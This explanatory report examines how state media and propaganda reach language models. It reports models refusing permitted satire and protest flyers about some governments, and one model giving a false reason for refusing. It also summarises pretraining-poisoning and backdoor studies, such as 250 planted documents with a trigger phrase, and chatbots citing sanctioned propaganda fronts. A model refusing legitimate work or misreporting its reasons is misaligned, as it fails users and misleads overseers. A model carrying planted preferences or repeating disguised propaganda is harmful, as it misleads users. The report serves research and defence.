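Dilution matters at least as much. The extra training used only scripted news, whereas just 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated text. CulturaX is also multilingual, so if Chinese made up 5% of it, the matching documents would be about 0.08% of the whole corpus.

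Some evidence suggests that text can have an effect at such a low share. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was false or one-sided text placed at random positions. Some of this text was invented conversations that favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, or gave a wrong answer to a factual comparison. After post-training, the models still leaned measurably towards the planted answers, and one model said that California is larger than Texas.

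This answers part of the objection about order, because the planted text did not come last. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, and the planted text covered only a hundred comparisons, or about a million tokens each if divided evenly. State media covers thousands of subjects, so any one of them will usually get a much smaller share. The planted conversations also resembled the test questions, whereas a newspaper article about a party congress is very different from a user's question about democracy.

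Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Before post-training, the shift towards the favoured company was about the same at every model size, especially at the higher shares. But the larger models were trained on more data, so the same share meant more planted text. At 0.1%, the smallest model was trained on about 2.6 million planted tokens and the largest on about 52 million. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fixed number of articles would have less effect on a larger model.

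Post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples then removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the largest ones kept under 15%. If the planted text had raised a model's preference for Boeing from 50% of comparisons to 80%, keeping 15% of that change would leave it at about 54%. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who counted any effect they could still measure as persistent.

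When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, they similarly found that the effects of all three collections became smaller but did not disappear. Their main experiment used English post-training, which may have left the model's Chinese answers relatively unchanged. Commercial developers post-train on far more data in many languages, so the shift in a finished product could be much smaller than in Llama 2. But commercial models still answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if some of the effect survives.

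### Political content in corpora and in models

Another approach is to examine models that developers trained in the normal way and ask whether their political positions match those in their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of open models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they used a language model to sort sampled documents into those that supported a policy and those that opposed it, and calculated

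stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* and *O* are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. With 60 documents for a policy and 20 against, the stance is 40/80 = 0.5. They measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each of which they put to the model in 72 versions, 30 times per version.

The correlation between the data and the models averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was already above 0.9 for Olmo 3 before post-training, which suggests that political positions form largely in pretraining. The comparison avoids the problems of order and dilution because it uses real training runs.

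These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on only eight points, one per issue, and for one of the three families the correlation was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's positions would therefore match almost any of these corpora about as well as its own, which makes it hard to attribute those positions to particular documents. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model. They also studied only English text and did not look at state media separately.

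### What the 250-document study measured

One result seems to suggest that even a tiny amount of propaganda would be enough to change a model's answers. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could change the behaviour of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The method failed with 100 documents.

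In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured a behaviour unrelated to opinions. They trained models to produce gibberish after one particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. In a smaller experiment, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

A model easily learns what follows a trigger phrase because the rest of the corpus doesn't contain conflicting examples. If a phrase appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the best prediction after that phrase is gibberish, no matter how large the corpus is. By contrast, if 100,000 documents already discuss a political question, such as whether China is a democracy, 250 more make up about 0.25% of the discussion, and the model also has to predict the other 99.75%.

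The study therefore doesn't support the claim that 250 articles can change a model's political views. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour survives post-training, and they list how much data more complex behaviours would need as an open question. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

Filtering would be almost useless if a model's political views depended on a small fixed number of documents, because a filter that caught 99% of the 3.1 million matched documents in CulturaX would still leave 31,000. If views depend more on the balance of the training text on a subject, an imperfect filter can help, and so can adding other sources. The experiments with planted preferences don't show which is closer to the truth, because they varied the number of planted documents and their share of the text together. A small number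 of articles is most likely to matter on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, such as a newly invented accusation against a minor official.

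## Comparisons of commercial models' answers across languages

Outside researchers cannot remove documents from the training data of GPT or Claude and retrain the models. Waight and colleagues instead compared commercial models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China. A model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media has affected it, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones.

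An Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT in English and Chinese whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy.

### How the comparison works

In November 2023 the researchers put 261 questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Seventy were about China, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". The rest were the same kinds of questions about other countries' leaders and institutions, such as Donald Trump and the German Bundestag.

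The researchers then translated every answer into the other language so they could show each pair entirely in English or entirely in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer that reflected more positively on the subject, without knowing which came from the Chinese question. When the subject was China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time. For other subjects they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

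Within that second average, most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions about other countries and the English one on others. A larger test, with 828 questions about six countries and language models as judges, suggests why. Answers to questions asked in Chinese also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea (between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time), but the researchers found no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. This fits the researchers' account, because Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments.

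On China itself, the Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Waight and colleagues note that the gap grows with model size, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for that. Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude answers and GPT-4o judged the GPT answers, so each also judged its own. The estimates barely changed when the researchers corrected them using a human-labelled sample.

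A score of 50% means that the answers in the two languages are equally favourable, not that they are neutral. If a model's English answers about China were unfairly harsh, fair answers in Chinese would always be rated more favourable. As in the training experiment, a more favourable answer is not necessarily wrong or unattributed; "It depends on how you define democracy", for example, is defensible.

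### Questions from real users

Few people ask chatbots questions such as whether a parliament is a rubber stamp, so the researchers also looked at WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. Of 98 such requests they read, 46 were for a piece of writing, typically for school or work, and 29 were for information or an opinion, such as "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?", a question about China's former premier.

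They then repeated the comparison with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Loaded wording can't easily explain a difference between the languages, because the English translation of a loaded question is loaded too. Real questions can be loaded in this way; one user, for example, asked whether "so-called public intellectuals" who criticise the government would cause harm.

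### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden. This excluded Arabic and French, because many governments and publishers write in those languages and a model's answers could reflect any of them. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

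The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were often less favourable in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues connect this to research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases demand for negative news.

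The pattern was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models. The researchers attributed this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures. Their choice of leaders may also have contributed, because in most countries half of them were from the opposition, and a model that reflects a government's view would be unlikely to praise its opponents.

### The same tests on 2026 models

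In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, on the website Good Authority, the researchers explain that peer review took almost a year and a half. Companies had largely retired the models in the paper by the time it came out in May 2026, so the team repeated the audits on newer ones.

*Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries (the original 37 and China). A correlation of −1 would put every country exactly on a falling line, so the figure measures how regular the pattern is, not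 how large the differences are. Adding China, where the researchers already knew of a large gap, may have strengthened the correlation slightly.

The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones because the researchers changed how they handled refusals. In the original audits, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. So if a model refused in English but answered in Chinese, the Chinese answer would tend to win, whatever it contained. The repeat excludes every question that a model refused in either language. This avoids that problem, but it may remove the most sensitive questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the international test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, according to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site.

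DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows what a comparison between languages can miss. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the time, which looks like the mildest kind of slant. But its English answers were already strongly favourable, and described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". To compare models within one language, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* and estimates the chance that A beats B as

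*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

*Cross-Model Audit* describes the method. In a head-to-head comparison with the average model, DeepSeek V4 Pro had odds of about 40 to 1 of giving the answer more favourable to China, which means it would do so about 98% of the time. A small gap between languages can mean that a model has little slant or that it has the same slant in every language.

### Refusals to criticise certain leaders

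Besides describing a government favourably, a model can protect it by refusing to criticise it. The Associated Press story mainly covered a study of such refusals, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's content decisions. Board member Nic Suzor led the study with two staff members, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver. One of the models they tested is Meta's, but the company had no role in the research.

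In March 2026 the board sent requests to ten models in English, from an internet address in Australia. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive places, and 14% of those about the others. The board also counted a flyer or limerick without any criticism as a refusal.

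The average conceals large differences between models. The table shows the eight for which the report states both rates.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
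| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (called Claude Sonnet 4 in the report) refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and once explained that it couldn't write one about Xi "or any other political leader". That explanation was wrong, because it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The board warns that models' stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why they refuse.

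The models' opinions followed a different pattern from their refusals. When the board asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user should support a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places. A general slant towards authoritarian governments would produce the opposite result.

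They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of those 232 answers, compared with 18 of 145 for the permissive places, so many of them may reflect caution rather than approval. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes advised against protesting but never recommended supporting a restrictive government, which also suggests caution. DeepSeek-V3's answers are harder to explain as caution, since all 60 of its answers about China were favourable.

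The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals, but it lists training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Every request was in English, so the language of the question can't explain them. Speech laws can't explain all of them either, since Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. If the refusals come mainly from post-training that makes models avoid contentious or risky subjects, filtering state media out of pretraining data would do little to reduce them.

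### Other explanations for the language gap

The audits by Waight and colleagues compare finished products, so the gap between languages could have causes other than state media.

Translation is the easiest explanation to test, and it is unlikely to account for the gap on China, though it may add noise. Machine translation might make answers sound warmer, or a Chinese word for "dictator" might be less harsh than the English one, but the judges saw each pair of answers in both languages, so they read each answer both in the original and in translation. The same question templates also produced no clear pattern for Britain and the United States, where a translation effect would probably have appeared too.

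Models may also give more positive answers about everything in some languages, perhaps because they are less capable in those languages. The researchers checked this by asking about the United States and China in all 37 languages. Answers about those two countries did not generally show the same relationship with press freedom, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. The English baseline could also distort the results if English writers are especially favourable to free countries. Replacing English with Spanish gave similar results for all four models, and replacing it with Chinese did so for all except Claude 3 Sonnet.

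The influence of ordinary writers' views is harder to rule out, and comparing Chinese and English answers isn't enough to do it. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and a model would learn this even without government influence. The results from the 37 countries make this less convincing as a full explanation, because if models were only learning people's fondness for their own country, answers in Swedish should be more favorable to Sweden too.

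But ordinary opinion may depend on press freedom. People who read only approved news may come to believe it, and people who fear the police write carefully. The government would then have shaped what ordinary people post, but a filter for state media would not remove those posts, and a filter that did would be hard to justify.

None of the study designs rules out post-training as an explanation for the differences between languages. If a developer's post-training works better in English than in Chinese, it could correct a slant in the English answers and leave it in the Chinese ones. The training experiment with Llama 2 is consistent with this, because the effect of state media shrank when the researchers used Chinese examples in post-training. Post-training might also teach a model to soften its criticism when the user's language suggests that they live somewhere criticism is dangerous.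 This would produce the same relationship with press freedom even if the corpus contained no state media. The Oversight Board's study can't settle the matter because it did not vary the user's language or location.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That conclusion is reasonable, but state control includes both what a government publishes and what it stops others from publishing. The audits cannot separate the effects of the two, and filtering can address only the first because it cannot replace missing text.

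### Criticism that nobody published

When a government bans critical reporting, the training data in that country's language may contain less criticism, as the researchers point out on Good Authority. A hypothetical example shows how this limits what filtering can correct. Suppose a corpus contains 60 documents that support a president, 50 of them written by the government, and 5 that criticise him. Without censorship, people would have published another 45 that criticise him. The last column uses the stance measure from the study of political content in corpora, which is supporting minus opposing documents, divided by their total.

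| Corpus | Supporting | Critical | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Government text removed | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Government text kept, missing criticism added | 60 | 50 | 0.09 |
| Government text removed, missing criticism added | 10 | 50 | −0.67 |

Even a perfect filter leaves the corpus biased towards the president, and it leaves the model only 15 documents to learn about him from. The last row shows what citizens would have written if they had been free to, and no filter can turn the first row into it. Missing criticism could also explain why the copy of Llama 2 trained on ordinary Chinese web pages became more favourable to the government, though the opinions of the people who wrote those pages could explain it too.

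A developer would have to find the missing criticism elsewhere, for instance in the work of exiled journalists, foreign reporting or translations. For China, a model has often learned some of it already. In many of the pairs the judges compared, the same model gave a more critical answer in English. Part of the problem, then, is that what it learned in English doesn't carry over to its Chinese answers. Post-training in Chinese might help, or a developer could have the system translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues warn that such fixes would remove a visible symptom and leave the influence of state media in place. The fixes would also help less with a country like Turkmenistan, because much less is written about it in English.

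Labelling can't supply the missing criticism either. But in the example it would preserve the fact that 50 of the 60 favourable documents came from the president's own government. Both filtering the text and leaving it unchanged would lose this useful information.

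## Tests with false claims, sanctioned outlets and retrieved documents

Some tests ask questions whose answers depend partly on definitions, such as whether China is a democracy. Others use false claims, such as the Russian story that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. A chatbot may repeat this story because it learned it in pretraining, because it just found it through a web search, or because a leading question prompted it to, even though it had no prior information about the story. A pretraining filter can only address the first cause, so these tests are most useful when they distinguish it from the other two.

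### What models know without searching

The simplest way to isolate training is to turn off the search tool. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors, did this for a benchmark it released in June 2026. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes the design. The institute worked with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks disinformation, to identify 14 Russian narratives on subjects such as the status of Crimea, the history of NATO and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. It then wrote neutral, biased and malicious questions about each. For the Baltic states, an invented set might be:

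- How did Estonia become part of the Soviet Union in 1940?
- Why did Estonia choose to join the Soviet Union in 1940?
- Write a post proving that Estonians freely chose to join the Soviet Union.

The second question contains a false assumption, and the third asks for disinformation outright.

The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to answers that repeated Russian talking points. Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did well, while the French company Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. The institute publishes the scores as open data on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*.

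A Claude model scored the test, and Claude models got the highest scores. Propastop's experts checked the scoring, but the Claude judge could still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Such a bias wouldn't explain the good results for Nvidia's and Alibaba's models, so it seems safe to conclude that several companies' models can reject well-known Russian narratives using only what they learned in training.

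It is harder to say which part of their training is responsible. Claude's pretraining data may have repeated these narratives thousands of times, with post-training teaching it to reject them, or the data on these subjects may have come mostly from historians and fact-checkers. Crimea and the Baltic annexations have also been written about widely, and a model that does well on them might do much worse on an obscure subject, such as an accusation against a Moldovan mayor. The scores also measure how well a model disputes these narratives, so a model could score well without being able to explain the Russian position to someone who wants to understand it.

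### Claims newer than the training data

Training data explains much less about a chatbot's answer when the claim first appeared after that data ends. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims that are currently spreading. In June 2025 it collected 330 answers, 30 from each of 11 chatbots. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 answers with false information (28.5%), 38 non-answers (11.5%) and 198 that refuted the claim (60%). The company's headline "fail rate" of 40% therefore includes the non-answers. Some of the claims concerned the Israel–Iran war and Moldova's elections, but others were about an American budget bill, and not all of them came from governments.

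The rate of false answers was about the same half a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in a January 2026 test of ten claims. In August 2026, NewsGuard and the American public radio network NPR asked 30 questions, and the chatbots rejected the false claims about 75% of the time, up from 60% in June 2025. The increase could reflect a different choice of claims as well as better models.

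Chatbots have also become more willing to answer. The fail rate, which counts declined questions as failures, fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, and NewsGuard attributes the whole drop to chatbots no longer declining. By August 2025 they answered every question and got 35% wrong. A chatbot that declines doesn't spread the claim, but it also doesn't tell the user that the claim is false.

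In its best-known audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false narratives from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The network had published 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites the year before, and NewsGuard traced at least 207 false narratives to it. Many people took the audit as evidence about training. The title of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* gives this explanation, but the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

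Retrieval is a more likely route than training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held hardly any pages from the network's English site four months before the audit came out. This doesn't rule out training, because AI companies also run their own crawlers, but most of the articles were so new that the models had little time to learn from them. The 33% doesn't measure Pravda's own influence, because the network writes nothing of its own and a chatbot could pick up the same story directly from RT or a Telegram channel.

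### When there is nothing else to find

The main criticism of the Pravda audit is that the chatbots may have repeated Pravda's claims because they found little else on the subject. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Suppose a user asks whether Ukraine is putting dead soldiers in meat products. Serious newspapers don't publish articles saying that this did not happen, so until a fact-checker writes about the story, the search tool's only close matches are the pages that spread it, and the model answers from those. NewsGuard's June 2025 report makes a similar point about fast-moving news, where false claims reach chatbots before accurate reporting exists.

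Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that the study attributed to the Russian state. The Odessa Journal reports that the rate was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for malicious ones, and that these citations were more common on topics with little reliable information.

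Loaded questions probably raise the rate by pressing the model to agree and by supplying the propagandist's vocabulary as search terms. The language of the question mattered less. ISD's summary, *Talking Points*, gives 12 of 60 answers for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for German and French. The Russian sources that appeared for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English, so a gap in one language can let in propaganda written in another.

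Li and colleagues compared state-controlled media from Russia and Ukraine in their dataset and found 215,984 distinct English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They extracted individual facts from these articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of the topics contained facts from the Russian side only. Western newspapers cover many of the same topics, but as more newspapers block crawlers, a chatbot that searches only freely available pages could find mostly the Russian version.

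A deliberate campaign can exploit a data void by seeking out subjects that nobody else covers. Removing or blocking the network's pages should help if their volume is the problem. But if the problem is a lack of other sources, blocking those pages leaves the chatbot with no information, and publishing an accurate account that it can find would do more good.

### Citing a source and believing it

A chatbot can cite RT to refute it, so citation counts are weak evidence of whether the model adopted the claim. The counts also depend on the definition of a state source. A study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That is three times ISD's figure, but the two studies asked different questions and counted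 different things. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 event, a speaker described a test in which Grok also showed users posts by pro-Russian influencers on X. The researchers had not counted these posts.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined what models did with the material they cited. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting content into chatbots' answers. The report studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it.

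According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers put 50 claims from ten R-FBI articles to five models in English, German and French. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) gives a total of 3,000 answers, which works out at four for each combination of claim, model and language.

| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Treated R-FBI's material as a legitimate part of the debate, or endorsed it | 16.6% |
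| Discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% |

In one answer of the first type, GPT-4.1 Mini cited an R-FBI article as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian front-line warehouses and shops. In another, Mistral Small 3.2 supported a story about President Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining and cited what it called a months-long investigation by R-FBI.

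The second type is partly a failure of attribution. Naming an openly controlled outlet such as RT tells most readers whose claim they are reading, but a front organisation's name helps hide who is behind it. An answer that begins "According to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a human rights group" cites its source correctly but still misleads the user by not saying who set the group up. A training label would have the same problem if a developer copied it from the site's description of itself.

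OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model, available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product. The 16.6% figure may therefore be too high for these companies' current apps. A harsher critique, the flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with made-up stories about one time in six when asked leading questions about them, but rejects the inference from this that Russia rigged its websites for AI.

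Part of the evidence for rigging is weak. Miller reports that 98% of the R-FBI pages his team audited let AI crawlers extract text without limit, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's survey found that most websites are open to crawlers. Miller's other evidence is stronger. The answers cited R-FBI's content through 437 different links, on sites that referred to one another, so that one source looked like many. The pages also contained invented chains of attribution. These tricks are signs of deception, but they might also work on human readers and ordinary search engines, so they don't prove that AI was the main target.

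### Asking for RT by name

In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether six chatbots would give users news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets that the EU has blocked. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but gave in after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. In *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, Poukhli (2026) adds that chatbots sometimes produced summaries after opening web pages that explicitly stated the sanctions.

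RSF wants the EU to investigate, and Meta AI's refusals support its argument that compliance is technically possible. But the test measures whether chatbots provide access to RT's content, not whether they treat its claims as true. The user has already named RT, so a summary that begins "RT reports that" attributes the claims properly, and a journalist or historian may have good reasons to ask for one. A chatbot that refuses every such request can't help anyone find out what the Russian government is telling people. The results also have almost nothing to do with pretraining, since a model trained without any RT articles could still open RT's website and summarise today's front page.

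### The same models with different documents

Li and colleagues separated training from retrieval more cleanly by keeping the models fixed and changing the documents. They used 720 questions to ask which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They put each question in English and in the claimants' languages, so for Crimea they used English, Russian and Ukrainian.

The models answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from WorldStateMedia. The state media came either from the English collection, which governments largely aim at foreigners, or from the collection in other languages, which is mostly for readers at home. When asked a question in Russian, a model retrieved articles either from Russian outlets only or from the pooled state media of all the claimants. There were 16 settings for state media (four models, two collections and two ways of choosing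 articles) and eight for Wikipedia. The table shows how each source changed the agreement between a model's English answers and the researchers' answer key.

| Source of documents | Agreement fell | About the same | Agreement rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| State media | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The first row is nearly circular, because the answer key was based on Wikipedia and a model given Wikipedia text will naturally match the key more often. The second row is more informative because it compares state media with no documents at all. Giving models state media made their answers less accurate by this measure in half of the settings and seldom improved them. Each model's training was the same throughout, so only the documents can explain the change.

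The experiment also measured how much a model's accuracy depended on the language of the question. It compared how often the model agreed with the key in the language of the country that controls the territory with how often it did so in the other claimants' languages. A model that agreed 80% of the time in the first and 40% in the others would have a relative difference of 100%. When retrieval for each question returned only one country's English-language articles, the difference rose above 100% for two of the four models. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners may be more partisan, and that models may also accept a biased view more readily in English, but their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

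Pooling all the claimants' media made the answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the key. The model had two partisan accounts to compare but no independent one. This result is a reason for caution about trying to balance one government's propaganda by adding its rival's.

The experiment used four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B), and the researchers leave newer ones to later work. A current model may be better at noticing that an article comes from an interested party. An ordinary web search would return other sources alongside the state media, so most users would probably see a smaller effect than the one in the experiment.

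### What a pretraining filter would change

A pretraining filter couldn't stop a chatbot from finding R-FBI's latest article, summarising RT on request or searching for a two-day-old rumour. These cases make up most of the alarming results, and they can be addressed in the search tool. A company can block a web address there on the day someone exposes it, whereas a change to the training corpus takes effect only with the next model. Blocking has limits too, as the 437 links to R-FBI's content show. The search tool could instead attach a note about who runs each source. That note would be in the model's context when it answers, unlike a label from pretraining.

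A filter could change the answers that models give from memory, which matter when a product has no search tool or the model doesn't use it. Some models score low on the Estonian benchmark, which measures these answers. A filter could raise their scores, although better post-training might do the same. A filter might also affect how a model treats what it retrieves. If the training data often repeats the claim that there are American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the model may be more likely to accept a new article about them. Testing this guess would require giving the same article to two models, one trained with the state text and one without.

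Filtering would do harm if a model had to read a false story to recognise it later. This seems unlikely for the meat story, because general knowledge is enough to make it doubtful. For other stories, a model can rely on fact-checks, which describe the claim and its origin. Knowing about the source also helps, but the source's own pages are a poor place to learn about it. R-FBI calls itself a human rights organisation, while news reports and sanctions notices connect it to Prigozhin. A model therefore needs to have read about the narrative or its publisher, but doesn't necessarily need the original articles.

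Blocking R-FBI's web addresses would leave the news reports and fact-checks in the corpus. A topic filter like the one Tilde used, which dropped Russian text about war and geopolitics, would delete both the false story and its rebuttal. A filter that matches copied wording could also remove a fact-check that quotes the original at length.

The original articles are more valuable where nobody has written a rebuttal, or where the clue to the source is in the wording. In the dataset from Li and colleagues, one Russian outlet writes that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one that Russia "annexed" it. The researchers had a program use yes-or-no questions to tell the two countries' reports on Crimea apart, and in 93.9% of cases it checked whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. A model trained on many such articles that show which side wrote them could recognise "rejoined"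 as the Russian government's term even on a page with no byline. If the articles don't show who wrote them, the model may learn that "rejoined" is one of the normal words for what happened in 2014.

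## How well coordinated state content can be detected, and what is caught by mistake

A developer who wants to remove or label state-coordinated text can look for it in four main ways: checking who published a page, searching for wording copied from known state text, training a classifier to recognise propaganda, and looking for accounts that act together. All of them miss some state text and flag some ordinary text. A wrong flag does more harm in filtering, which deletes the document, than in labelling, which keeps it but gives the model false information about its source.

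Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of state-coordinated documents that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Suppose 10 documents in a pile of 100 are scripted, and a detector flags 12 documents, of which 8 are scripted. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/12, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

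F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.73.

### Lists of outlets

The simplest detector is a list of web addresses. Someone chooses the outlets and finds their addresses, and a program flags every page from those addresses. Li and colleagues used a language model to suggest addresses for the channels, newspapers and other assets of 640 state media outlets, then checked each address by hand. The program doesn't analyze the text of a page, so the method takes little computation and works in any language.

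Even matching web addresses against a list of sites produces small errors. Waight and colleagues point out that one site's address can contain another's, for example when a page forwards visitors to a news story, so a program that searches for the news site's name will also flag the forwarding page. A list cannot be used on two of the collections that make up CulturaX, because their addresses are missing or faulty.

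The bigger problem is how much state text appears on other sites. Only 12.2% of the 3.1 million matched documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news address. Suppose a developer blocked all of these addresses:

- matched documents removed: 12.2% of 3.1 million, or about 380,000;
- matched documents left in: about 2.7 million;
- all documents removed: 7.64% of 189.5 million, or about 14.5 million.

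About 2.6% of the deleted documents would be matches, only slightly more than the 1.64% expected from deleting documents at random. The counts are approximate because the researchers calculated the percentages without documents that lack usable addresses. They also built their list to measure where matches come from, and a developer would probably choose a narrower one. A narrower list would delete less ordinary text but catch even fewer matches.

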